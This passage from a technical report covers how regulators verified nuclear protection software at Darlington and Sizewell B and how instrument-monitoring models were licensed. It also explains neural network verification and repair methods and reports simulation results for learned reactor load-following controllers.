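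Ontario Hydro, the utility, had already written the software and tested it extensively when the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, raised concerns in 1987. The programs worked, but the board doubted that anyone had engineered them properly, and many of the design documents did not exist. It turned for advice to David Parnas, a specialist in software engineering. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, describe the procedure that Parnas proposed:

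1. The utility and the reactor's manufacturer wrote a mathematically precise description of what each shutdown system should do, in the form of tables.
2. A team of analysts read the code and wrote a table for each subprogram, giving its outputs directly in terms of its inputs.
3. A separate team compared the two sets of tables and investigated every mathematical difference to see whether it changed the system's behaviour.
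4. The board went through the results with the utility and the manufacturer, at a meeting that an independent consultant moderated.

A simplified table for a high-pressure trip might look like this. The deadband is a small gap below the setpoint that stops the output from flickering.

| Measured pressure | Output |
|---|---|
| At or above the setpoint | Trip |
| Below the setpoint by less than the deadband | Same as the previous output |
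| Below the setpoint by the deadband or more | No trip |

The three rows cover every possible pressure and do not overlap, which a checker can confirm without running the code. If the table derived from the code had "no trip" in the middle row, the comparison would expose the difference, even if no test had used a pressure in that narrow range.

Kelly, an engineer on the project, worked 60 to 70 hours a week for a year with almost no software tools. One subroutine with 34 executable lines needed about 21 pages of tables, and the full set filled 24 two-inch binders. Kelly estimates that the labour cost about $18 million and that total spending eventually exceeded $30 million. The utility agreed to the review reluctantly because, by Kelly's reckoning, interest on the idle plant came to about $1.8 million a day, so ten days of delay would have cost as much as the labour.

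The board licensed the plant in 1990, but only for a fixed term, and it prohibited any change to the shutdown software during that term. It was satisfied that the software was safe as it stood, but worried that even a small change might require repeating the entire verification. The utility had just spent millions showing that the software was correct, but the board ordered it to redesign the software for this reason.

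Kelly thinks the exercise did nothing for safety. In Kelly's view, it concentrated on whether the code met its requirements, neglected whether the requirements met their purpose, and left out the compiler, the timing and the core of the operating system. Wassyng and colleagues are more positive, mainly about the method that grew out of the exercise, but they agree with Kelly that the after-the-fact verification was very costly. Nobody credited the software with a reliability figure because, as Kelly notes, its reliability could not be quantified.

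For the redesign, engineers checked the design against the requirements and then the code against the design, which made each step smaller. Lawford and Wassyng describe custom tools that turned the tables into theorems for PVS, a program that helps construct and check proofs. The engineers also listed likely changes in advance and confined each to its own module. Where they could, they verified a constant over a range of values, so later changes within that range would not need a new proof. The regulator then audited a "slice" of the finished product that the developers could not predict.

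### Sizewell B

Sizewell B was the first British reactor with a computerised primary protection system. In 1991, according to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to using the software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, made an acceptable safety case. The inspectorate wanted excellence of production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from prototype to production. The ONR now makes a very similar two-part demand for production excellence and independent checks.

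Sizewell B's software did more than Darlington's. According to Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station*, besides monitoring neutron levels, it calculated the approach to a low DNBR, the heat produced per metre of fuel, and whether any control rods were out of line. Four separate sets of equipment did this, and any two could trigger a protective action. The Independent reported that the government's safety advisers feared that such complex software would contain undetected design faults and that the secondary protection system would not be an adequate backup.

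Nuclear Electric's response included static analysis, the examination of a program without running it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes how analysts used a tool called MALPAS to trace the paths through the code and work out how each output depends on the inputs, then compared the results with the specification. Ward also cites a paper by two Nuclear Electric engineers on demonstrating that the contents of the memory chips are equivalent to the source code. Such a demonstration addresses part of Kelly's complaint about Darlington, because a compiler can introduce errors even when the source code is correct. In 2020 the engineering company Atkins chose MALPAS to check the protection software at Hinkley Point C, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software*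 (2020).

The secondary protection system did not use computers, so a software fault in the primary system could not disable both. TU Dortmund's lecture slides *Verlässliche Systemsoftware* (2024) give avoiding such shared failures as the reason for the diverse design. A backup of this kind also lowers the reliability that the software must be shown to have. If two systems each failed once in a thousand demands, and their failures were independent, both would fail about once in a million demands. The failures may not be independent, however, because both systems could, for example, rely on the same mistaken analysis of an accident.

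British regulators use reliability figures cautiously. In its review of the British EPR design, the ONR listed a justification of the revised reliability figures for the protection systems, individually and in combination. Its guidance describes computer-based safety systems as too complex for traditional reliability assessment and calls for a case-by-case demonstration instead. Research for the ONR concluded that no single method can accurately estimate software reliability. The reliability figure credited to such a system is therefore partly a judgement about the quality of the evidence. Testing can support the figure directly, but only with a very large number of failure-free tests.

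### Learned models that check instruments

American plants have traditionally calibrated their safety-related instruments by hand at every refuelling. Each check costs between $900 and $2,000, yet fewer than 5% of the instruments need any correction. In 1998 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body, asked the NRC to let plants use statistical models to identify which instruments needed calibration. Each instrument could then go up to eight years between calibrations. The NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, which University of Tennessee researchers wrote for the agency, explains the proposal and the agency's July 2000 evaluation of it.

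The models learn from past plant data how instrument readings normally move together. Some are neural networks, while others store past plant states and predict readings by weighting the states most similar to the present one. The monitoring system subtracts the predicted reading from the actual one. If the difference is moderate, technicians should calibrate the instrument at the next outage, but if it is large, the plant must treat the instrument as inoperable.

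The NRC staff were sceptical at first. The models check an instrument only at the plant's current operating point, which is usually far from the trip setpoint. Their predictions are less accurate than the reference signals technicians use, and nobody can trace that accuracy to a national standard. Technicians would also inspect the instruments less often. EPRI replied that the NRC should judge the method as a whole. A slightly less accurate check that runs throughout the year can catch a fault that an annual or biennial check would miss for months, and technicians would still calibrate at least one instrument in each redundant group at every refuelling.

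The NRC largely accepted this argument. It concluded that monitoring, taken as a whole, gave higher assurance that the instruments were working. But it attached 14 conditions, which any plant would have to meet in its own application before it could calibrate less often. The most demanding ones dealt with uncertainty:

- The licensee had to put a numerical bound on every uncertainty in the model's estimate and account for it in the acceptance limits or the setpoint calculations.
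- If the model accepted an instrument, there had to be 95% probability at 95% confidence that its drift was no larger than the setpoint calculation assumed.
- The algorithm had to distinguish a drifting instrument from a real change in the plant, with administrative controls as a fallback.
- Unless the licensee could justify including them, the method could not cover instruments that normally read near the top or bottom of their range.

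Other conditions required isolation from the safety instruments, quality assurance for the software, and a full test with signals of known accuracy before each scheduled use.

The *Technical Review* gives a formula that shows what the first two conditions mean in practice. Let A be the allowance for drift and calibration error that the plant's setpoint calculation already contains, P the uncertainty of the model's prediction, and S a penalty for checking the instrument at only one operating point. The largest acceptable difference between prediction and reading is then

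D = √(A² − P² − S²).

Suppose A is 1.5% of the instrument's range and S is zero. If P is 0.9%, the instrument may differ from the prediction by 1.2% before the plant must declare it inoperable. If P is 1.2%, the limit falls to 0.9%, and if P reaches 1.5%, the limit is zero. The trip setpoints don't change, so a poor model forces the plant's owner to declare instruments inoperable sooner but doesn't reduce the safety margin. A licensing argument for a learned controller could copy this arrangement by narrowing the controller's permitted operating band as its uncertainty grows.

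The evaluation took about two years and approved only the general concept. The NRC did not review either of the two algorithms EPRI had described. American plants were slow to use monitoring to relax calibration. In 2005, at least seven stations had tried or were using monitoring software, but V.C. Summer was still preparing to apply for permission to extend its calibration intervals. In August 2021, the NRC approved a method from AMS, an instrumentation company, for monitoring pressure, level and flow transmitters. AMS says the method can extend calibration intervals to 12 or more operating cycles.

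The *Technical Review* also reports tests of what happens when a model's assumptions fail. For the third volume, which the NRC published in 2008, the Tennessee team trained a model on data from high-power operation and then gave it readings from lower power. The model became much less accurate and much worse at detecting drift. The team concluded that no nonlinear model can correctly extrapolate beyond its training data. An average uncertainty calculated beforehand does not reveal this problem, because it does not depend on the current readings. The team recommended a separate check that scores each prediction from 0 to 1. The score is zero whenever the readings fall outside the training range, and otherwise depends on how close they are to the nearest stored example.

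This finding complicates load-following, because most plants have run at constant output and have the fewest records of the conditions in which a load-following controller would work. Developers can add simulated data, but then the calculation must also include the simulator's uncertainty. Real records can also contain faults. The Tennessee team found that automated cleaning tools could miss a stuck or slowly drifting sensor if its readings stayed within the normal range, and advised plants to have a designated person inspect the training data.

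Dennis told the September 2025 workshop that the 2000 evaluation and the later review inform how the NRC approaches modern AI. Both are useful precedents, but monitoring is an easier task than control. A monitoring model recommends maintenance without moving control rods, and a technician can check whether it was right by calibrating the instrument. A controller's decision to inject 40 litres of boric acid usually has no reference value to compare it with. An uncertainty condition for a controller would therefore have to apply to the result of the decision, such as how far the axial offset strays over the next day.

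### What carries over to a neural network

In *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants*, Parnas, Asmis and Madey believe that software is usable in many safety-critical applications if people can systematically compare its behaviour with the engineering specifications. At Darlington, that meant comparing a description of what the engineers wanted with a description of what the code did. For a neural network, the description of what the engineers wanted is mostly missing. None of the network's weights, the numbers set during training, corresponds to a requirement, so a reviewer has nothing to compare them with.

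The second description exists but is too long to read. In the most common type of neural network, each unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, and every combination of active units produces a different formula. A small network with ten inputs and one layer of 100 such units can have up to about 19 trillion combinations, and each would need its own row in a Darlington table.

A network trained to imitate an expert comes closer to having a specification. Beja-Battais and colleagues trained networks to copy an optimiser, which reviewers could examine as ordinary software. They would still have to show that the networks agree with the optimiser in every state that matters, including those the training runs never visited.

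Several of the other methods survive, at least in part.

| Method | Earlier use | With a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis of the code | Sizewell B | Can find errors in the program that runs the network, but not undesirable behaviour that comes from the weights |
| Checking that the installed program is the reviewed one | Arkansas, Sizewell B | Works: the licensee compares the installed weights with the tested ones |
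| No changes without a new review | Darlington | Works, but rules out learning during operation |
| Confining each change to one module | Darlington redesign | Fails inside the network, because retraining can alter every weight |
| Bounding uncertainty at 95/95 | Instrument monitoring | Works for measurable results, within the conditions that the data cover |
| Isolation and a different kind of backup | Arkansas, Sizewell B | Works, because it does not depend on understanding the program |

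Testing also carries over, but it is less effective. A tester can read a conventional program to find where its behaviour changes, such as at a setpoint, and then test each side. A network has too many of these boundaries to examine one by one. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which consultants wrote for the regulator, illustrates how defects can go undetected between test cases even when the testing is robust. The consultants also warn that reviewers often cannot easily walk through a learned system's decisions in the way that the Canadian board walked through Darlington's tables.

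The regulator's audit of a slice has a similar weakness for a neural network. In a conventional program, a well-made slice is reasonable evidence about the rest, because the same people followed the same process throughout. A network's good behaviour at 90% power is much weaker evidence about its behaviour at 50% after a xenon transient. An auditor could still learn something about the care taken in development by examining a slice of that work, such as one batch of training data or one set of test results.

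The strictest of these reviews were for systems that had to shut the reactor down. A load-following controller could reasonably face a lighter review, as long as the protection system remains separate and can still handle the controller's worst errors. Wassyng and colleagues say that separating safety from control was of "immeasurable importance" at Darlington, and noted in 2011 that the industry was already under pressure to relax this separation.

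Even without a full specification, engineers can write down things a controller must never do. Asmis, who was involved in the Canadian review, describes the regulator's main need as evidence that software meets its requirements and "does nothing unsafe". For a network, showing that it does nothing unsafe is the more promising goal. A rule such as "never dilute the boron when the axial offset is above a stated value" is short enough for anyone to read, and a reviewer can ask for proof that the network obeys it for every possible input.

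## What mathematical proof can establish about a learned controller

Unlike a test, which shows what a controller did in one situation, a proof covers every situation in a stated range, including those nobody thought to test. For example, to prove that a network obeys the rule "never dilute the boron when the axial offset is above a stated value", an engineer has to show that no combination of inputs with the offset above that value produces a dilution command. This is an open-loop claim because it concerns only the network. A claim that the axial offset stays within its band is closed-loop, because it also depends on how the plant responds, and is much harder to prove.

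### Bounding a network's output

The units that output either zero or a weighted sum are called ReLUs, and ReLU(z) is the larger of z and zero. Verification tools use a method called bound propagation, which passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once instead of listing the combinations of active units. If a reading lies between 2 and 4 and a unit computes three times the reading minus 5, its output lies between 1 and 7. The tool does this for every unit in the first layer, uses the resulting ranges as inputs to the second layer, and continues to the last layer. The final range contains every output the network can produce from those inputs, so the method cannot prove a false claim. But the range may be wider than necessary, which can make the proof of a true claim fail.

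A toy power controller shows how much the width matters. Let x be the deviation of reactor power from its target, in percent. One step later the deviation is

x_next = 0.9x + u + w,

where u is the controller's correction and w is a disturbance between −0.5 and 0.5. The controller has learned u = −0.4x, which two ReLU units can express:

u = −0.4 ReLU(x) + 0.4 ReLU(−x).

The limit is |x| ≤ 5. The engineer wants to prove that a plant inside the limit will still be inside it one step later.

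For x between −5 and 5, the term 0.9x lies within ±4.5. Each ReLU unit outputs a value between 0 and 5, so u lies within ±2. Adding the worst cases gives 4.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 7, which is over the limit, so the proof fails. But this sum combines x = 5 with u = +2, and the network actually outputs −2 at x = 5. The tool treated the terms as independent and ignored how the correction depends on the power.

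Splitting the range restores some of that connection. For x between 0 and 5, the second unit is off, u lies between −2 and 0, and the bound is 4.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 5. The negative half gives the same result by symmetry. If the tool splits the range again, the worst piece is 2.5 to 5, where u is at most −1.

| How the tool treats the range −5 to 5 | Bound on the next deviation | Does it prove the 5% limit? |
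|---|---|---|
| As one piece | 7 | No |
| Split at zero | 5 | Yes, with nothing to spare |
| Each half split again | 4 | Yes |
| Exact calculation, x_next = 0.5x + w | 3 | Yes |

The controller was safe throughout, and only the proof improved. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence that a controller is dangerous, unless the tool finds a specific input that makes the controller violate the limit.

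In this example, pieces of width h give a bound of 3 + 0.4h, so a bound of 3.1 takes 40 pieces. Better tools need fewer because they bound each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers, which preserves the dependence on x. Between −5 and 5, ReLU(x) is never below x, and ReLU(−x) is never above 2.5 − 0.5x. The correction u is therefore at most 1 − 0.6x, and the next deviation is at most 0.3x + 1.5. This bound is largest at x = 5, where it equals 3, the exact answer, without any splitting. The choice of lines matters. ReLU(x) is also never below zero, but using that line instead gives a bound of 5.

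In larger networks, small errors build up from layer to layer, so tools combine linear bounds with splitting. They calculate the bounds, set aside the pieces where the proof succeeds, and split the rest, either by input range or by whether a particular unit is on. This method, called branch and bound, continues until the tool has proved every piece, found a real counterexample or run out of time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools in that year's contest worked this way, using graphics processors for speed. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also searches automatically for the lines that give the tightest bound.

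### Following the plant through time

A closed-loop proof repeats this calculation while the plant evolves. The aim is to find the reachable set, meaning all the states the plant could get to from given starting states under given disturbances. The exact set is usually out of reach, so the tool calculates a larger set that is certain to contain it:

1. The engineer specifies the starting states as a range for each variable, along with the largest disturbances.
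2. The tool bounds the controller's output over all those states.
3. It puts the states, outputs and disturbances through the plant equations and obtains a set that contains every possible next state. It also bounds the states the plant passes through between two decisions.
4. It checks whether any of these states breaches the limit.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, starting from the new set.

Calculation errors can grow quickly in this loop. Suppose the toy plant starts within ±1%. Its true deviation always stays in that range, because each step halves the deviation and adds a disturbance of at most 0.5. A tool that treats the terms as independent calculates 1.8 after one step, then 2.8, 4.2 and 5.9, so it reports a possible breach on the fourth step purely because of its arithmetic.

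A proof for 50 steps doesn't cover the 51st. But if the set of states the plant could be in after a step lies entirely inside the set before that step, the plant can't leave that earlier set, and the proof holds for all time. In the toy example, one step shrinks the range from ±5 to ±3, so a single step is enough. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use this test in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* to certify controllers for an unlimited period.

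### Proof by barrier function

A barrier function gives a result for all time without following the plant step by step. The engineer looks for a function B that assigns a number to every state, with zero marking a boundary the plant can't cross. Write f for the plant equations and π for the controller. B proves safety if it meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
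3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x, π(x), w)) ≤ 0 for every allowed disturbance w.

If B starts at or below zero, it stays there at every step, so the plant never reaches an unsafe state. For a plant that changes continuously, the third condition can be that B is falling wherever it equals zero.

For the toy plant starting within ±1%, B(x) = |x| − 1 works. It is at most zero for every starting state and positive beyond the 5% limit. The next deviation is at most 0.5|x| + 0.5, so it stays within ±1% whenever the current deviation does. If the model is right, this proves a safety margin of at least four percentage points between the power and its limit.

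For a reactor, the limit often cannot serve as the barrier function's boundary. After a drop in power, the axial offset may be well within its band while xenon buildup is about to push it out. The barrier function has to exclude such states, so it must depend on iodine and xenon as well as on the offset. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, describe barrier functions as difficult to construct and to verify at scale.

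One approach is to train a second neural network as a candidate for B and check it with a verification tool. The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this type, in which a single network combined the plant, the controller and the candidate. Each tool had to decide whether the candidate respected the limits and whether the plant could ever leave the region the candidate marked out. Three tools solved all 12, proving six candidates correct and six wrong. The plants had two to six state variables. Engineers also use barrier functions to block unsafe actions during operation, but that doesn't require a proof about the learned controller.

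### What the tools can do now

The annual competitions give the best picture of what is practical, because the organisers run every tool on comparable hardware with a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part and that the main track had 16 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 sets. α,β-CROWN won both years, and in 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%.

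Most of these problems are open-loop, and parameter count is a poor guide to their difficulty. One set uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters but covers only small changes to particular pictures, whereas a control rule has to hold over a wide operating range. The closest comparison is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 units, and some of the original proof attempts took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

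Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, even though a wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns only ten. α,β-CROWN and CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, had one each, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The count includes missing or invalid counterexamples, and Agate had 955, partly because of a bug in writing them out. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second and had none.

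A regulator can check a counterexample by running the network on it. An answer of "proved" is harder to check, because the competition doesn't yet require tools to output a proof that a separate program could verify. Ladner and colleagues list this as a longer-term goal. Until then, the most practical check is probably to run several independently written tools on the same claim. Rounding is another problem, because many tools analyze the network using exact arithmetic, while the installed network rounds its calculations. An engineer can reduce this risk by proving a slightly stricter limit than the plant needs.

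Closed-loop problems have their own competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 benchmarks with two to 12 state variables, covering 0.4 to 40 seconds of operation. Several come in more than one version. The verification tool CORA proved 14 of its 23 cases, found violations in seven and could not decide two.

| Task | State variables | Hidden layers in the controller | Time covered | CORA's result |
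|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring a small drone to a set height | 12 | 3 layers of 64 units | 5 s | Proved in 33 s |
| Steer a robot around an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 units | 6 s | Proved in 412 s |
| The same task, robust training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 units | 6 s | Proved in 2 s |
| Dock a spacecraft within a speed limit | 4 | 2 layers of 256 units | 40 s | Undecided after 95 s |

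The 12-variable drone proof is impressive, but six of the variables start at exactly zero, so the starting set is much smaller than one in which all 12 vary. In another benchmark, where a controller balances a pole on a cart, CORA succeeded only after the team cut the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original length, which left less than 3% of the original set of starting states. The docking problem has only four variables and fairly simple equations, and simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated reachable set "explodes over time", as it did in the toy example with crude bounds.

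A proof also depends on assumptions about the controller's timing, which are easy to overlook. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, found that one tool got different results from the others on two benchmarks because it modeled the controller as acting continuously, while the others held the controller's output constant between decisions. A reactor controller that decides on boron every few minutes is far from continuous, so a reviewer should check that the proof uses the timing of the installed system.

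### Repairing a controller when the proof fails

When a proof fails, blocking the action that led to the breach often comes too late, because the mistake may have happened many steps earlier. A car that is already going too fast will hit the obstacle whatever the controller does next, and a reactor with too much iodine in one half of the core has a similar problem. Retraining can correct the early mistake, but it may also introduce new ones elsewhere.

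Kresse and colleagues developed ReachECO, which uses a failed proof to find where to repair a controller. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into small cells and take one fixed action in each. The method follows the reachable set forward until some part of it fails the safety check, then looks for a different action there that would keep the plant safe. If there isn't one, it goes back a step and looks for an action that would keep the plant safe for one step longer, and so on. Along the way it can record states from which no available action avoids a breach. Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for a single controller that satisfies them all. The proof then resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect.

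In a car-steering task, the original controller caused no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the proof failed at the third step. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, several of which the simulated runs almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the proof failed because of rare accidents that the runs missed or because its bounds were too wide. The reason may not matter much for a licensing case, since a small change to the controller made the proof succeed.

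The method also repaired five cruise controllers and proved that they would never hit the car in front, assuming that car held a constant speed. The repairs improved performance too, raising average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. When the team instead retrained standard neural networks for 200,000 further steps, none became completely safe even in simulation. In a version of the docking task, ReachECO certified three controllers until the spacecraft had docked. None of the three needed changes to more than 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. These controllers differ from the one CORA failed to verify, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the form of a controller can matter as much as the power of the verification tool. The result for the robot in the table also suggests this, since robust training made its controller about 180 times faster to verify.

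This kind of repair would ease the worry that led Darlington's regulator to prohibit software changes. A ReachECO patch changes actions only in the listed cells, so a reviewer can see what has changed. Part of the proof must still be rerun, because a new action in one cell can send the plant into states it would not otherwise reach.

Any controller that ReachECO returns is certified, but the repair can fail, in which case the method reports that it found none. The search takes a lot of computation when it has to look many steps ahead. In the smaller version of the cruise task, verification and repair took an average of 163 seconds when the method kept no record of the hopeless states, and 3 seconds when the team supplied the exact set in advance. Reactor engineers know a good deal about which xenon states lead to trouble, and that knowledge could shorten the search in the same way. Kresse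 and colleagues tested only systems with few variables, and they call scaling to larger ones the most important remaining challenge.

### What the proof takes for granted

A closed-loop proof applies to the plant only if the plant behaves like the equations in the proof. Suppose the coefficient 0.9 in the toy example is really 1.35. A deviation of 5% could then grow to 5.25%, so the proof would be wrong about the reactor even though it is correct for the model. An engineer can allow for some uncertainty by giving the coefficient a range. If it lies between 0.8 and 1.0, the bound rises from 3 to 3.5 and the proof still succeeds. A wider range is more likely to include the true value, but it makes the claim harder to prove.

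The same applies to the sensors. If the power reading can be wrong by up to 0.5 percentage points, the bound rises from 3% to 3.2%. A sensor that has drifted by 6 points could take the plant to 5.4%, which is past the limit. Someone therefore has to show that the instruments stay within the assumed error, and that still requires the calibration records and drift allowances in the plant's setpoint calculations.

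Checking a controller's response to sensor errors is useful, but it is not a closed-loop proof. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated every action that a robot's controller might take at a given position if its sensors were slightly wrong. They scored each controller by the share of sampled positions at which all those actions stayed within a safety margin. Their own method scored highest, at 99.1%. A controller trained without any safety constraint scored 98.4% but collided in 15% of its runs, while one trained to limit its average safety cost scored 97.4% and collided in 4%. He, Huang and colleagues rightly conclude that average costs can hide risks, but the collision figures show that their score can hide them too. The score covers only one action at a time, at the positions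 the team sampled.

Without reliable equations for the plant, a guarantee can only be statistical. Ma and colleagues train a neural network to predict the plant's next state and measure its errors on data not used in training. With 99 measured errors, for example, the next error has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest, so they use that value as the bound. A 5% risk of exceeding the bound at each step would add up, so they also use a bound that covers a whole run. They include these bounds in the reachability calculation as disturbances.

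This fits the nuclear industry's practice of attaching probabilities to its claims, but it isn't equivalent to a 95/95 value. The 95% is an average over the sets of measurements the team might have collected, so an unlucky set could give a bound that is too small. The 95% also holds only if future operation resembles the measured operation, so bounds calculated before refuelling may not hold afterwards.

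### How far this is from a reactor

The load-following problem that Beja-Battais and colleagues studied gives an idea of how large a reactor control problem can be. Their model divides the core into six parts and tracks the iodine, xenon and power in each, which makes 18 variables. Two boron concentrations, the position of the control rods and the energy of the incoming water bring the total to 22. The controller also receives 30 inputs that are known in advance, such as the expected demand.

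| | 2026 closed-loop benchmarks | Published reactor problem |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 to 12 | 22 |
| Time covered | 0.4 to 40 seconds | 48 hours |
| Controller | For example, 3 layers of 64 units | A few hundred units in total |

Most of the difficulty in a proof comes from the plant. Tools already handle networks the size of this controller, and the pole-balancing benchmark covers 500 decisions, more than the roughly 300 the reactor controller makes in a run, judging by the number the team recorded.

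Part of the difficulty is the number of variables. Cutting each of 22 ranges in half once produces about 4.2 million boxes. Cutting each into 40 pieces, as the simple method needed for a bound of 3.1 in the toy example, would produce more than 10³⁵. Good tools need fewer boxes because they split only where they have to, but these figures show why a method that works for four variables may be useless for 22. Even verifying a network on its own is a problem for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. No algorithm can always calculate the exact reachable set for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous change with sudden switches.

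The reactor model has sudden switches. Injecting boric acid and diluting it are described by different equations, so the tool has to compute both cases whenever the controller's possible outputs include both. The program that moves the control rods also jumps between speeds. Some variables change about a hundred times faster than others, and the tool must take short time steps to track the fast ones. Xenon takes two days to settle, so the tool needs many of these steps, and each one can widen the calculated set a little.

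A developer could make the problem smaller by modeling the core as only an upper and a lower half, which would need about ten variables and so fall within the range of the benchmarks. The developer would then have to bound the difference between the small model and the full one and add it to the proof as a disturbance. The proof will fail even for a good controller if that difference is large, but if it is small enough, the result would be a guaranteed band for the axial offset, the kind of figure the plant's accident analysis needs from its control system. The developer could also prove the claim separately for many narrow sets of starting conditions and let the controller run only in those where the proof succeeded.

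Open-loop rules are a more realistic starting point. Proving that a network never dilutes the boron when the axial offset is above a certain value requires no model of the plant. The network is also small, although it has 52 inputs, compared with five for the collision-avoidance networks. The result would hold for any combination of readings in the stated range, including incorrect ones. But the rule would apply to the measured offset, not the true one, and obeying it would not by itself keep the reactor within its limits.

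## How learned reactor controllers perform in simulation

No one can yet prove that a full reactor model under a learned controller stays within its limits for 48 hours, so developers usually run the controller in a simulator and count how often the plant breaks a limit. Simulating 22 variables over 48 hours is easy, but the count depends on how well the simulator matches the plant and which runs the developers chose.

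### Imitating an optimiser

Beja-Battais and colleagues, at Université Paris-Saclay and the French reactor manufacturer Framatome, report some of the clearest figures for load-following. Their networks copy an optimiser that looks 30 minutes ahead and chooses three boron commands, each lasting ten minutes. The axial offset, here the difference in power between the two halves of the core as a share of the total, must stay within five percentage points of a target that depends on demand. A run is feasible if every constraint holds from start to end.

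The team recorded 260 training runs from the optimiser and added 100 made with a method called DAgger. They added these because a network's small mistakes can take it to states that the optimiser never reached. In DAgger, the network controls the simulated plant while the optimiser calculates the right command for each state, and those commands become new training data.

The team compared four networks. Two were plain, with layers of 64 or 128 units. The other two used separate branches to process the slow variables (iodine, xenon and boron), the fast ones (such as power and rod position) and the inputs known in advance, then combined them. One of these was also trained to reduce duplication among its internal features. The team tested each network on 1,000 new 48-hour runs, first alone and then as the source of the optimiser's starting guess.

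| Network | Difference from the optimiser's commands | Feasible runs, network alone | Feasible runs, optimiser with the network's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 64 units | 0.80% | 94.1% | 100% |
| Plain, 128 units | 0.98% | 92.2% | 99.6% |
| Separate branches | 0.78% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Separate branches, less duplication | 0.68% | 95.3% | 100% |

The optimiser without any network broke no constraints in any of its runs. The best network failed in 22 of 1,000 runs. Each run lasts two days, so that network would break a constraint about once every three months of continuous load-following, and the worst network would do so about every 26 days.

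In the failure the team illustrates, power was rising about 15 hours into the run when a last-minute change in demand required it to fall quickly, and the network let the axial offset drop below −5%. The team writes that most violations were small but does not give their sizes, reasoning that a run either stays within its limits or does not. A plant's owner would still want to know the sizes, because a small extra allowance in the accident analysis might cover an offset of 5.2% but probably not one of 9%.

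Using the network only to supply the optimiser's starting guess nearly eliminated the failures and cut computing time by 16 to 18%. The saving was larger after abrupt changes in demand, when the previous plan, which the optimiser usually starts from, no longer fits. Four of the 1,000 runs with the larger plain network were still infeasible, even though the optimiser made every final choice. The team does not explain these failures. The optimiser stops after at most 30 iterations, so a bad guess may have left it with an answer that broke a constraint.

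A network on its own was about 17 times faster than the optimiser, but a reactor may not need the speed. The optimiser took 348 seconds for a whole run, including about 20 seconds to simulate the plant. That is roughly one second per decision, and each command lasts ten minutes. The speed might matter more on a slower computer in the plant, but on these figures a British licensee would struggle to justify running the network alone.

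### Why a closer copy can break more limits

The network that copied the optimiser most closely had 47 infeasible runs, while a slightly less accurate one had 22. That difference is probably too large to be due to chance in the choice of test runs, though the team does not report how much the results would vary if it retrained each network. Accuracy was some guide, since the least accurate network had the most infeasible runs. But the two networks with nearly equal errors of 0.78% and 0.80% had 22 and 59 infeasible runs, so a reviewer who saw only the errors would have missed most of the difference.

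Suppose two networks each make 300 decisions. The first is wrong by 0.1 kg of boric acid or water per second every time. The second matches the optimiser exactly 299 times and is wrong by 1 kg per second once, when the axial offset is 4.9 points from its target and still moving away. The second network's average error is one-thirtieth of the first's, but it breaks the limit. Training to reduce the average error gives a mistake near the limit the same weight as a mistake of the same size anywhere else.

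Reporting how well a network reproduces recorded decisions does not show that it is safe. Developers also need to let it control the simulated plant and count the violations. Beja-Battais and colleagues did this, and they recommend against using their networks without a safety filter.

The team drew its 1,000 test runs from the same random generator as the training runs, with low demand at night and peaks in the morning and evening. It acknowledges that this is not a strict test outside the training range. The code, reactor model and data are confidential, so a regulator with access to the files could repeat the count, but a member of the public could not.

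### What drives the network's output

The team also measured how sensitive its networks are to each input. It calculated how much a small change in the input would alter the network's internal features, and how much a change in those features would alter the boron command. It scaled the results by how much each input normally varies, averaged them and displayed them as heat maps.

Boron concentration and the fast variables explained most of the network's output. This makes physical sense because the command acts directly on the boron, and the axial offset depends only on the fast variables. A reviewer would have had good reason to question the network if the maps had shown it relying mainly on an input with no plausible connection to the offset.

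The maps were much tidier for the networks with separate branches, which the team counts as a gain in interpretability. Some of this follows from the design, since a branch that receives only slow variables cannot mix them with fast ones. Because the maps show averages over many states, they describe what usually influences the network's output, but an operator could not use them to find out why the network mishandled the change in demand at hour 15.

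### A language model that moves control rods

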